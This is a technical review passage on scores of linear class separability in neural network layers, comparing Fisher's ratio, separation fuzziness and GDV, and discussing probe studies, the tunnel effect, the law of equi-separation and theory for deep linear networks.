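The identity holds for any class sizes if F uses each class's own variance. Zhang and colleagues' version of Fisher's score sums the squared deviations of all points, which gives the larger class more weight. Suppose class A has variances 1 and 9 in two uncorrelated coordinates, class B has variances 9 and 1, and δ is (1,1). F and LS2 are highest along (1,1). If class B has nine times as many points as A, Zhang and colleagues' version is highest along a direction about 33 degrees away. Their score also depends on the sample size, and duplicating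 every point halves it.

Fuzziness fits into the same scheme when the classes have equal sizes. Along the mean-difference direction, which Zhang and colleagues used in their experiments,

normalised LS2 = 2/(2 + fuzziness).

Curves of the two scores on the same balanced two-class data therefore contain the same information. Unequal sizes break this link, because He and Su weight each class by its share of the points. If these shares are p and q, then

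fuzziness = (pV_A + qV_B)/(pqΔ²).

One-vs-rest problems with ten equal-sized classes have p = 0.1 and q = 0.9. In the six-point example, listing each point of B nine times produces this ratio and raises fuzziness from 0.95 to 1.12. Listing each point of A nine times instead raises fuzziness to 4.14. F and normalised LS2 stay at 2.11 and 0.679 in both cases.

### GDV

The generalized discrimination value, GDV, compares distances between points instead of variances. Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, first subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by twice its standard deviation. They then calculate

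GDV = (d_within − d_between)/√D.

Here d_within is the mean distance between two points of the same class, averaged over classes, and d_between is the mean distance between points of two different classes, averaged over pairs of classes. D is the number of coordinates. Distances grow with dimension, and dividing by √D offsets this so that layers of different widths have comparable scores.

The six points have a standard deviation of 12.09, so the rescaling divides every distance by twice that, 24.18. Before rescaling, the average distance is 18 within A, 6.67 within B and 17.78 between A and B. The two within-class averages have a mean of 12.33, so GDV is (12.33 − 17.78)/24.18, or about −0.225.

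Schilling and colleagues describe GDV as zero for randomly shuffled labels and −1 for perfect separability. They illustrate the scale with two round Gaussian clouds centred at (0,0) and (1,1). The score is −0.72 when the standard deviation in each coordinate is 0.2, and −0.14 when it is 1.

Two classes of equal size reach −1 only if each collapses to a single point, which is far more than separability requires. With other class sizes or more classes, −1 has no special meaning. For example, two classes score −1.67 if one has eighteen points at 0 and the other has two points at 1, and three classes of equal size collapsed to 0, 1 and 2 score −0.82.

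The correction for dimension is also imperfect, because copying a coordinate can change GDV. Schilling and colleagues report that embedding data in a higher-dimensional space leaves GDV unchanged, but they demonstrate this by copying a coordinate of Gaussian clouds that look the same in both coordinates. Consider a dataset with ten points at each corner of the unit square, where the first coordinate determines the class. Its GDV is −0.48. Copying the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the class, changes GDV to −0.36, and copying the first changes it to −0.60. Both operations are injective linear maps, so linear separability stays the same.

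In a larger test, Schilling and colleagues applied random linear maps to 10,000 artificial datasets. GDV averaged −0.115 before the maps were applied and changed by up to about 0.1 in either direction. They conclude that such maps can improve or degrade class separability. But square random matrices are almost always invertible, and invertible maps preserve linear separability, so the GDV shifts they produce don't reflect a change in linear separability.

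### Clusters are not the same as separable classes

GDV is best when classes form compact clusters, but linearly separable classes need not be compact. Let class A be the ten points (0,1), (1,2), …, (9,10), and let B be (1,0), (2,1), …, (10,9). The classes form two parallel diagonal strips, separated by the line x = y. The best F is infinite and fuzziness is 0, both perfect scores. But GDV is +0.02, slightly worse than for random labels, because points at opposite ends of the same strip are much further apart than neighbours on different strips. The ratio Tr(SS_b)/Tr(SS_w) is only 0.03 for the same reason.

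Rotating the strips until they are parallel to an axis changes their GDV to −0.40. A rotation preserves all distances, but GDV rescales each coordinate separately, and after the rotation this rescaling widens the gap between the strips relative to their length. Classes that are not linearly separable can also score better than the diagonal strips. For example, ten points at each corner of the unit square with XOR labels have a GDV of −0.18.

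Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, found a similar gap between two other scores. SSR is the sum of squared distances to the class means, divided by the sum of squared distances to the overall mean. LSSR is the lowest SSR any linear map of the data can produce, and it equals VCI for two classes of equal size. On random samples with XOR labels, both scores were above 0.99. For elongated classes that a line separates easily, SSR was 0.75 and LSSR was 0.22. Ni and colleagues conclude that LSSR is the better indicator of linear separability.

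In *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, Liu and Wu (2026) fed BERT, a 12-layer language model, 800 sentences that each used one of four grammatical patterns. The GDV of BERT's summary vectors for these sentences was lowest at layer 4, at about −0.072, which they call the point of "optimal linear separability". But linear classifiers already identified the pattern with more than 90% accuracy from layer 2 onwards, against 25% for guessing. The GDV minimum therefore marks the layer where the clusters were most compact relative to the distances between them, which is a different property from linear separability. *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2025) reports classifier accuracy and GDV separately.

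Separable classes may not be clusters in a stricter sense, even with a wide gap between them. Gauss, Scheipl and Herrmann (2023), in *DCSI*, require both a gap between classes and connectedness within each class. A class made of two distant clumps fails the second condition, though a line may separate it from the other class. A uniform cloud that a line cuts into two classes fails the first. Their index uses the smallest distance between classes and the largest step needed to link the points within a class, ignoring isolated points. Both distances equal √2 for the diagonal strips, and lengthening the strips changes neither, so the index, unlike GDV, doesn't penalise long classes.

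### When the class means coincide

Two classes with the same mean are never linearly separable, because the shared mean lies in the convex hull of both. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (Zarka, Guth and Mallat, 2020) uses such classes, with different covariances, as an example of a Fisher ratio of 0 that a nonlinear layer can raise. If the highest F over all directions is 0, the classes are therefore not linearly separable, but they can still be close to it. Suppose class A has 99 points at 1 and one at −99, and class B has 100 points at 0. Both means are 0, so F, LS1 and LS2 are all 0. A cut at 1/2 still classifies 199 of the 200 points correctly, and LS* is 0.99.

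Fuzziness has a worse problem, because it takes its best possible value, 0, when the class means coincide. SS_b is then the zero matrix, and so is its pseudo-inverse. The class means of the raw XOR points coincide, so fuzziness rises from 0 to 2 when the hidden layer makes the points separable, wrongly suggesting that the layer mixed the classes. Moving the raw point (1,1) to (1.02,1) makes the means differ slightly and raises fuzziness from 0 to about 10,000. When the means nearly coincide, the score can be either enormous or perfect, depending on the software's threshold.

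### The case against Fisher's score

Zhang and colleagues prefer their measures to Fisher's score, which they say relies on means that outliers can distort, needs a computationally intensive eigenvalue decomposition, and has an unbounded range that makes single values hard to interpret. They also report that its curves fluctuate more during training.

The objection about outliers is sound, but it applies equally to LS2. Moving the point at 35 to 350 nearly halved LS2 and worsened all three discriminant-based scores.

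| Class A (class B is 0, 1, 10) | F | Fuzziness | GDV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 20, 35 | 2.11 | 0.95 | −0.225 |
| 8, 20, 350 | 0.60 | 3.36 | −0.021 |

LS* didn't change, but it is robust to such outliers only if the search covers all directions, because the mean-difference shortcut makes it depend on the means again. For example, suppose class A has five points each at (1,1) and (1,−1), and class B has five each at (−1,1) and (−1,−1). LS* along the mean-difference direction is 1. If one of the points at (1,1) moves to (1,91), a vertical line still separates the classes, but the mean-difference direction becomes nearly vertical and LS* along it falls to 0.75.

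The scores also require similar amounts of computation. For two classes, the best direction for F can be found by solving one system of linear equations, as for LS2, without an eigenvalue decomposition.

Reporting F/(1 + F) instead of F fixes the unbounded range. *TopoSteer* (2026) reports that LayerNavigator, a layer-selection method for language models, already uses a score of this form, between-class scatter divided by total scatter. The change of scale also helps explain why the curves vary less. When F rises from 9 to 99, F/(1 + F) rises only from 0.90 to 0.99. This makes plots easier to read, but it compresses differences between layers whose classes are already well separated.

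A stronger objection is that a higher Fisher ratio doesn't guarantee fewer errors. Zarka and colleagues trained linear classifiers on several representations of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One representation had a multiclass Fisher ratio of 13 and an error of 34.8%, while another had a ratio of 12 and an error of 27.7%.

However, a large enough F does prove separability. In a set of n numbers, none lies more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean, so two classes of n points each are linearly separable if F exceeds 2(n − 1) along any direction. The threshold is 4 for the six points and 1,998 for two classes of 1,000 images, so in practice F is rarely large enough to prove separability.

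The table below compares the scores for two classes. The entries for LS1, LS2 and F apply to the best direction. All three take little compute along the mean-difference direction, but they can then change under an injective affine map.

| Score | Range | Cost | Effect of one outlier | Same after uniform rescaling? | Same after injective affine maps? | Does the best value prove separability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
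| Best linear accuracy | larger class's share to 1 | NP-hard | small | yes | yes | yes |
| Support vector slack, fixed C | 0 upwards (low is good) | quadratic programme | grows with distance on the wrong side | no | no | yes |
| LS* | 1/2 to 1 without ties | NP-hard | small | yes | yes | yes |
| LS0 | 0 to 1 | NP-hard | small | yes | yes | yes |
| LS1 | 0 to 1 | linear programme over all pairs | grows with distance | yes | yes | no, because of ties |
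| Normalised LS2 | 0 to 1 | one linear system | large | yes | yes | yes |
| D-LSM | 1 − \|B\|/\|A\| to 1 | combinatorial search | large if a target point strays | yes | yes | yes |
| Fisher ratio F | 0 to infinity | one linear system | large | yes | yes | yes |
| Fuzziness | 0 upwards (low is good) | low | large | yes | no | only if the means differ |
| GDV | at least −1 for equal classes (low is good) | all pairwise distances | large | yes | no | only for equal classes |

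## Does separability rise from layer to layer?

When researchers probe a trained classifier on new images of the classes it has learned, accuracy usually rises with depth and then levels off. Other measurements rise less regularly. Scores based on spread can stall or worsen over the first layers, and probes for classes outside the training task often do best in the middle layers.

### Probes on ResNet-50

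In 2016, Alain and Bengio probed a ResNet-50 already trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The network has 16 residual blocks, which are groups of layers whose result is added to their input. A block's full output contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, so they pooled each channel over the height and width of the image, giving each probe one number per channel.

| Position | Numbers per image | Validation error of successive probes |
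|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0.99 |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.88 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 0.87, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77, 0.69, 0.67, 0.62, 0.57, 0.51 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.31 |

The error rises only once, from 0.76 to 0.77 at block 8. The input error of 0.99 was measured on three numbers, one for each colour, rather than on the image's pixels. If the pooling was an average, the full outputs were at least as linearly separable as the pooled ones at every depth, because averaging is linear.

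The probes also received more input features at deeper blocks, but this explains little of the fall in error. The error fell by 0.63 between blocks 1 and 16, and 0.53 of that came from steps between blocks of equal width. When the width doubled at blocks 4 and 8, the error changed by only 0.01 each time, in opposite directions. When it doubled at block 14, the error fell by 0.10.

Alain and Bengio controlled the number of features differently in Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, by giving each probe 1,000 randomly chosen outputs from its layer. Probe error again fell almost steadily with depth. This method has its own bias, because 1,000 outputs were a quarter of the smallest layer but less than 1% of most other layers.

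The training objective does not require separability to rise steadily from layer to layer. The loss depends on the hidden layers only through the final linear classifier, so it directly encourages separability only at the last hidden layer. Alain and Bengio call separability in earlier layers a by-product and do not explain why it rises so regularly.

### GDV curves of perceptrons and ResNet-50

In 2019, Schilling and colleagues measured GDV on test images in multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks made only of fully connected layers. GDV is more negative when classes form tighter clusters that are farther apart. Each network had 15 hidden layers, either all with 256 units or narrowing from 256 to 116. The datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

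The curves had up to three parts: GDV first stalled or worsened, then improved rapidly, and finally levelled off or improved slowly.

| Dataset | Early layers without improvement | Layers of rapid improvement | GDV after the rapid stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 5 | about −0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 5 | about −0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 5 | about −0.1 |

The raw pixels had a GDV of about −0.15 for Fashion-MNIST and −0.03 for CIFAR-10, and all 15 layers together changed the CIFAR-10 value only slightly. Narrowing the layers barely changed the curves.

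Schilling and colleagues call the early stretch an "energy barrier" and suggest that complex data need preparatory steps that merge classes before separating them. GDV alone can't establish this, because it can worsen at a layer where linear separability stays the same or improves.

They also trained perceptrons with 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers on CIFAR-10. At any layer the networks shared, their GDVs were about the same. Schilling and colleagues had expected them to differ, because training adjusts the weights backwards from the output. They suggest that each dataset has one best sequence of transformations, but they compared depths only on CIFAR-10. The three-layer network ends before the GDV starts to improve rapidly, so its output layer must classify from points that are hardly better clustered than the pixels.

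For ResNet-50, the GDV curve looks quite different from the probe curve. Schilling and colleagues tested a network trained on ImageNet on photographs from Caltech-101, which has different object categories. GDV stayed nearly flat through most of the network's 175 layers (counting every operation as a layer), with no stretch of rapid change. It dropped sharply at the second-last layer, which is fully connected, and rose again at the final softmax.

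This experiment used a different score and different classes from Alain and Bengio's, so its flat curve doesn't contradict their falling probe error. The late drop isn't a gain in linear separability, because a fully connected layer without its activation is an affine map, which can't increase it. Schilling and colleagues attribute the drop to this layer combining features from separate positions in the image.

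### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, proposed that large classifiers divide into two parts. The early layers, the extractor, build linearly separable outputs. The remaining layers, the tunnel, compress those outputs and add little to accuracy. They tested perceptrons, VGG networks (plain chains of convolutional layers) and ResNets on 32 × 32 pixel images.

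"The Tunnel Effect" trains a probe on each layer and places the start of the tunnel at the first layer whose probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. It also reports results for a 98% threshold.

| Network | Training data | Start at 95% | Start at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
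| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

For CIFAR-10, Masarczyk and colleagues estimate that the extractor occupies around five of the perceptron's 12 hidden layers and around eight layers in VGG-19. The end of the extractor is much less definite in ResNet-34, where raising the threshold by three percentage points moves it by nine layers.

The threshold is also relative to the network's final accuracy, so "linearly separable" here means that the probe classifies the images nearly as accurately as the full network does. A network with a final accuracy of 60% would enter its tunnel when the probe reaches 57%, with 43% of the images still misclassified.

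Inside the tunnel, the geometry of the layer outputs changes even though probe accuracy hardly changes. Masarczyk and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of each layer's outputs and counted the singular values larger than a thousandth of the largest. This count, the numerical rank, fell to about ten, close to the number of classes, in the perceptron and VGG-19. In VGG-19, points also moved towards their class means while the means moved apart. The rank stayed higher in ResNet-34 and spiked at layer 29.

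In perceptrons with 6 to 12 layers, the tunnel always began at layer 4, so extra depth only lengthened it. This resembles the shared GDV curve. Tasks with fewer classes needed a shorter extractor. On half of CINIC-10's classes, ResNet-34 reached the 95% threshold at layer 9 instead of layer 17.

Although the tunnel's weights changed little during training, accuracy fell substantially when Masarczyk and colleagues reset them to their starting values. A layer can therefore be necessary even if it doesn't change probe accuracy, because later layers depend on its output.

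### What compression does to other classes

Masarczyk and colleagues then fitted probes for ten CIFAR-100 classes to the networks trained on CIFAR-10. Probe accuracy was usually highest at the last layer before the tunnel, then fell through the tunnel along with the numerical rank. Among several other datasets, accuracy fell least on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10.

In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how general this is with 64 networks and 8,604 probes. Most of the networks were trained on 100 ImageNet classes, at resolutions from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224. For each of eight datasets not used in training, they divided the probe accuracy at the last hidden layer by the accuracy at the best layer. A ratio of 100% means there is no tunnel.

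| Average accuracy retained | Tunnel | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | negligible | 4 |
| 90–95% | weak | 8 |
| 80–90% | medium | 13 |
| under 80% | strong | 39 |

The effect was common in these networks, but its strength varied. Random cropping and flipping of the training images raised the average retained accuracy from 64% to 78%. Training on more classes also raised it, even when the total number of images stayed fixed. Greater depth lowered it, from 89% in an 11-layer VGG variant to 69% in a 17-layer one. Harun and colleagues also tested eight widely used networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including vision transformers. Only the two ResNet-50s had tunnels, and these were weak. In their revised hypothesis, the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data and can fill the whole network.

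Their results also show that the 95% rule does not reliably identify the layer where transfer begins to worsen. In one 17-layer network trained on small images, the probe for the training classes reached the threshold at layer 14, but accuracy on unfamiliar data had been falling since layer 9.

The two groups disagree about whether the tunnel learns anything specific to its task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. When they joined the extractor from the first stage to the tunnel from the second, accuracy on the first five classes was 92.5%, compared with 92.0% with the original tunnel. Harun and colleagues repeated the swap in a ResNet-18 trained on two sets of 50 ImageNet classes. Accuracy on the first set fell from 64.0% to 37.6% for small images and from 74.4% to 54.3% for large ones. Tunnels seem interchangeable only on easy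 tasks with few classes.

Intermediate layers can also transfer better than the last hidden layer when the classes stay the same and only the images change. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained probes on the changed images and found that the best intermediate layer in ResNets outperformed the last hidden layer by 1.6 to 16.8 percentage points, depending on the dataset. In vision transformers, the best intermediate layer ranged from 1.3 points better to 0.2 points worse. Using a different measure, Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024) found in *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization* that deeper layers do not always separate unseen classes best, and that a network can have high classification accuracy without separating those classes well.

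### Recent vision transformers

Tests on transformers show the same dependence on the task. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on 11 datasets, before and after further training on the dataset being probed. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a large version of ImageNet. After the further training, probes at the end of the network always did best. Without it, probes on the last layers did worse the more the images differed from the pretraining data. Earlier work had found the final layer best in most vision models, but had tested them only on ImageNet, which was part of their pretraining data.

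Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, extended the test to 15 vision models with 22 million to 7 billion parameters, fitting nearly 90,000 probes on 18 datasets. The models included DINOv3, which learns from images without labels, and AIMv2, which learns by predicting parts of its input in sequence. In one experiment, they trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on blurred or noisy versions. The best layer for probing moved earlier in the network as the corruption became more severe.

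They also probed nine language models on 24 text classification tasks. In eight of the nine models, a layer at 60% of the depth beat the final layer, by at most 1.3 points. These models are trained to predict text, so there is no particular reason to expect their last layers to separate the classes in these tasks.

The layer at which separability stops rising also depends on how fine the labels are. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) compares two labellings of the same ImageNet photographs, one with 300 classes and one that only distinguishes animals from objects. It reports that probe accuracy in a vision transformer levelled off around block 18 for the 300 classes but around block 11 for animals and objects. In ResNet-152, accuracy on the 300 classes peaked only at the end of the network.

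Training can make separability rise more steeply from layer to layer by lowering it in the early layers. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) reports that in EffVit, a small vision transformer, probe accuracy in the early blocks rose and then fell during training, while later blocks kept improving. This happened in versions with 4, 8 and 12 blocks.

### Why the curves disagree

The results conflict most clearly for perceptrons on CIFAR-10. Probes on Masarczyk and colleagues' networks reached 95% of the final accuracy by layer 4, but GDV in Schilling and colleagues' networks did not begin to improve until after layer 5. The networks differed in width (1,024 units against 256) and training method, so the layer numbers need not match exactly. Still, the comparison suggests that most of the gain in linear accuracy comes before the classes form clusters.

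Once a hyperplane separates the classes, the accuracy of a linear classifier cannot rise further, but a score based on spread can still change. For example, suppose the outputs are four points, (1, s), (1, −s), (−1, s) and (−1, −s), the sign of the first coordinate gives the class, and successive layers shrink s. The points within each class move closer together, while accuracy stays at 100%.

| s | Best linear accuracy | Within-class spread / between-class spread | Numerical rank | Margin if the second coordinate sets the class |
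|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 0.03 | 1 | 0.0009 | 1 | 0.03 |

The ratio of within-class to between-class spread, Tr(SS_w)/Tr(SS_b), improves more than a thousandfold while accuracy stays at 1. GDV doesn't change either, because it rescales each coordinate separately.

The last column suggests how a tunnel could harm transfer. A labelling that depends on the second coordinate remains linearly separable even after the numerical rank falls to 1, but a probe needs larger and larger weights to separate the classes. Masarczyk and colleagues trained their probes for 30 epochs at a fixed learning rate. Some accuracy may therefore have been lost because features had become too small for the probe to use in that time, not because the network had erased them.

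In real networks, the spread ratio can also move the opposite way in early layers. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito, 2026) tracked the ratio in perceptrons, VGGs and ResNets. It tended to rise above its first-epoch value in early layers and fall below it in later ones. A rise means more spread within classes relative to the spread between them, yet Sciandra and colleagues interpret it as a sign that early layers are making the classes easier to separate. This is possible because a layer that spreads all the points out may also open a gap between classes.

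Even the spread within classes depends on how one measures it. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) examines perceptrons with six hidden layers on four image datasets. After training, the ratio of within-class to between-class spread fell with depth. But a topological measure of within-class variation rose over training in the last hidden layer, ending at 5.3 times its initial value on CIFAR-100.

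Separability also depends on whether it is measured on training or test images. Schilling and colleagues found lower GDV on training images than on test images at every layer of their CIFAR-10 perceptrons. The gap can be large at the end of a network, where fitting the training set necessarily makes the training images more separable. The vision transformer that Wei and colleagues studied classified 99.98% of its 100,000 training images correctly, so its output layer could separate nearly all of them linearly, regardless of how well it would do on new images.

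Held-out probe accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it also depends on how well the probe generalises. In the smaller study by Odonnat and colleagues, each transformer block ends with an affine map that reduces the activation's output to a quarter of its width. An affine map cannot raise the best accuracy a linear classifier can achieve, yet on CIFAR-10 test images the best probe before this map scored 85.3% and the best probe after it scored 90.0%.

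## Does each layer contribute an equal share?

The probe and GDV curves in the previous section bend at different depths. He and Su found a far more regular curve when they plotted separation fuzziness, which is low when the classes are well separated. In the image classifiers they trained, every layer multiplied fuzziness by about the same factor. They call this the law of equi-separation:

D_l ≈ ρ^l D₀.

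Here D₀ is the fuzziness of the raw inputs, D_l is the fuzziness after layer l, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. An equal share therefore means an equal percentage reduction. If ρ is 0.5 and the inputs have a fuzziness of 16, four layers bring it to 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the first layer removes eight times as much as the fourth. Taking logarithms gives log D_l ≈ log D₀ − l × log(1/ρ), so a plot of log fuzziness against layer index should be a straight line that falls by log(1/ρ) at each layer.

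### How straight are the lines?

He and Su trained nine perceptrons on Fashion-MNIST, with 4, 8 or 20 layers and three versions of gradient descent. The correlation between log fuzziness and layer index ranged from −0.997 to −1.000, where −1 means that every layer reduces fuzziness by the same proportion. In the 20-layer network trained with Adam, each layer multiplied fuzziness by a factor ρ of 0.818 on average. At that rate, fuzziness halves every ln 2/ln(1/ρ) = 3.45 layers, and the 19 hidden layers together reduced it about 45-fold.

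Correlations this strong can occur even when the layers contribute unequal shares. Suppose the 19 layers achieve the same total reduction, but the drop in log fuzziness per layer increases steadily with depth, so that the last layer's drop is two-thirds larger than the first's. The first layer then cuts fuzziness by 14% and the last by 22%, yet the correlation is still −0.997.

For each setting, He and Su tried five or seven learning rates and kept the network that best fitted the law. The nine lines therefore show that training can produce nearly equal shares, but not how often it does. The task was also small, with 1,000 training images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels.

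### When does the pattern appear?

The law applies to training images late in training. Before training, fuzziness may rise with depth. During training, the lower layers improve first and the upper layers catch up. In one 20-layer network, the line was nearly straight at epoch 100, with a correlation of −0.996, but ρ kept falling, and fuzziness at the last hidden layer settled only after epoch 400.

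The pattern also depends on batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a common mean and variance over the batch of images in use. When He and Su removed this step, the pattern disappeared.

The pattern also depends on the architecture. It was slightly less clear in the convolutional networks AlexNet and VGG than in perceptrons. In residual networks the layer-by-layer plot was not straight, but He and Su recovered a line by plotting one point per residual block. They did the same for DenseNet-161, in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers. The fit was weaker in ResNet-18 than in shallower residual networks. Being able to choose how layers are grouped makes the law harder to refute, because a researcher can look for the grouping that gives the straightest line. He and Su also observe that blocks with more layers reduce fuzziness more, which suggests that blocks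 contribute equally only if they are similar in size.

### Do equal shares make a network robust?

He and Su argue that equal shares make the total reduction in fuzziness least sensitive to small changes in the weights. Let r_l = D_l/D_{l−1} be the ratio for layer l, and let R be the product of all m ratios. Suppose that a change in the weights adds the same small number ε to every ratio. Then R changes by about

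εR(1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_m).

For a fixed R, the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means implies that the sum in brackets is smallest when all the ratios are equal. Two layers that together reduce fuzziness to a quarter illustrate the effect:

| Layer ratios | R | R after adding 0.01 to each ratio | R after raising each ratio by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2601 | 0.2550 |
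| 0.25 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.2626 | 0.2550 |

The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends on how the ratios are perturbed. If every ratio changes by the same percentage, as in the last column, equal shares have no advantage. Some layers' ratios may also change more than others. If the ratio of layer l changes by c_l × ε, the total is least sensitive when each r_l is proportional to c_l. For example, if the second layer's ratio changes four times as much as the first's, the best split is 0.25 and 1.

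He and Su acknowledge that a constant perturbation is unlikely. They find it suggestive that the law needs batch normalisation, which makes layers more alike. But the argument concerns the fuzziness of training images, not accuracy on new ones, and it does not explain why gradient descent would produce equal shares.

He and Su compare two networks with about the same training loss and training accuracy. The one trained normally followed the law and classified 23.85% of test images correctly. The one trained with some weights frozen did not follow the law and classified 19.67% correctly.

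This comparison is weak evidence for a benefit of equal shares. It involves only one pair of networks, and both did poorly, given that random guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy. Freezing weights also changes what the layers can learn, so it could lower test accuracy regardless of the curve's shape. He and Su report that some networks with good test accuracy do not follow the law, and that further training can restore the law while test accuracy stays about the same or improves.

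### What has been proved for linear networks?

He and Su consider activations crucial to the law because they think linear maps leave fuzziness roughly unchanged, but Xu and Liu's example shows that some do not. The main proofs of equal shares also do without activations, since they concern deep linear networks, which are chains of linear layers.

A deep linear network computes a single linear map, but training can divide that map among the layers in a regular way. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, analyse the result of training under three main assumptions:

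- The training inputs are nearly orthonormal, meaning that each has a length of about 1 and is almost perpendicular to all the others.
- The network computes the smallest linear map that fits the labels exactly.
- The layers are balanced, meaning that they stretch their inputs by matching factors in matching directions.

With K classes of n images each, the whole network must stretch K directions by about √n. Balance divides this stretch equally among the L layers, so each layer stretches those directions by n^(1/(2L)). In almost all other directions, each layer keeps the small factor ε that it had before training. The class means lie in the stretched directions, while the differences between images of the same class lie in the others. Variances change by the squares of these factors, so each layer multiplies Tr(SS_w)/Tr(SS_b), the ratio of within-class to between-class spread, by about

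ε²/n^(1/L).

With ten images per class, six layers and ε = 0.3, this factor is 0.061, a sixteenfold reduction at each layer.

The theorem gives a lower and an upper limit for each layer's factor. Even with unlimited images per class, the upper limit for every layer after the first is 4^(1/L) times the lower one, so these factors could differ by up to 26% in a six-layer network. The first layer's upper limit is twice as high, about 2.5 times the lower limit. Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023) had earlier proved only an upper limit, 2(√K + 1)ε², in *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks*. This limit ensures that every layer compresses the classes if ε is small enough, but does not show whether they do so equally.

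Wang and colleagues can derive their assumptions about the weights only in a narrow setting. The inputs must be exactly orthonormal, with as many dimensions as images, and training must proceed in infinitely small steps from orthogonal starting weights to a perfect fit. For 30 images in three classes and six layers, the theorem also requires the starting scale ε to be below 0.02. The regularity extends well beyond these conditions. In experiments with starting scales of 0.1 to 0.5, the measured factors still lay between the limits. Wang and colleagues also found an approximately geometric decline in ReLU perceptrons and in a VGG-11 trained on ImageNet.

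The paper describes the class means as moving apart at a linear rate with depth, but its second result proves only that a lower bound on their separation rises linearly. If the inputs are exactly orthonormal, the class means are already perpendicular at the input.

A more recent theory gives exactly equal factors. In *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026) use a Bayesian model, which updates a probability distribution over the weights using the training data. They calculate the most probable similarities between images at each layer. Their key assumption is that swapping two images of the same class, or two whole classes, leaves the similarities between inputs unchanged. Under this assumption, each layer multiplies the trace ratio by the same factor, about 1 − r/N, where N is the layer width and r depends on the data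 and the architecture. L layers together multiply the ratio by about e^(−rL/N). In wide networks r depends on depth and width only through L/N, so doubling both barely changes the total reduction.

Real samples lack this exact symmetry. When Gawade and colleagues trained 16-layer linear networks on sampled data, the ratio fell more slowly than predicted in the first layers, then fell by the predicted factor in later ones.

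None of these theorems is about increasing linear separability. A linear layer cannot raise the best linear accuracy, and Zarka and colleagues prove that it cannot raise their multiclass Fisher ratio either. The trace ratio falls because the layers shrink within-class spread in directions that don't distinguish the classes. He and Su's fuzziness does not include spread in those directions.

Four orthonormal points show how fuzziness differs from the trace ratio. Let class A contain (1,0,0,0) and (0,1,0,0), and let class B contain (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,0,1). The class means differ along (1,1,−1,−1), and the weighted sum with these coefficients is 1 for both points of A and −1 for both points of B. Neither class has any spread in this direction, so fuzziness is already 0 before the first layer, while the trace ratio is 2. Fuzziness is also 0 for any other exactly orthonormal inputs. It therefore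 can't decrease in the setting where Wang and colleagues can derive all their assumptions, so the theorem can't explain He and Su's straight lines.

### Friction and noise

In *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2025) set out to explain why some networks follow the law and many do not. They trained perceptrons with seven hidden layers on 2,560 MNIST images, varying the strength of the nonlinearity and the amount of noise in training.

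They controlled nonlinearity with LeakyReLU, an activation that keeps positive numbers and multiplies negative ones by a slope α. At α = 1 the network is linear, and at α = 0 the activation is ordinary ReLU. They added noise by corrupting the images and labels, raising the learning rate, using smaller batches, and applying dropout, which sets a random share of unit outputs to zero at each training step.

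Their curves show the logarithm of Tr(SS_w)/Tr(SS_b), not of He and Su's fuzziness. The two measures gave similar results in ReLU networks, but fuzziness could not distinguish the layers in linear networks.

All four sources of noise produced the same pattern, which Shi and colleagues call a phase diagram:

| Training conditions | Shape of the curve | Layers that contribute most |
|---|---|---|
| Strong nonlinearity, little noise | concave: falls slowly, then steeply | deep layers |
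| Nonlinearity and noise in balance | straight | all about equally |
| Weak nonlinearity, much noise | convex: falls steeply, then slowly | early layers |

To explain this, they compare a network to a row of blocks on a rough surface. Springs join neighbouring blocks, another spring ties the first block to a wall, and a last spring pulls the final block towards a fixed point at distance y. Each spring represents a layer, and its extension represents how much that layer lowers the log ratio. Friction represents nonlinearity, and random forces on the blocks represent training noise.

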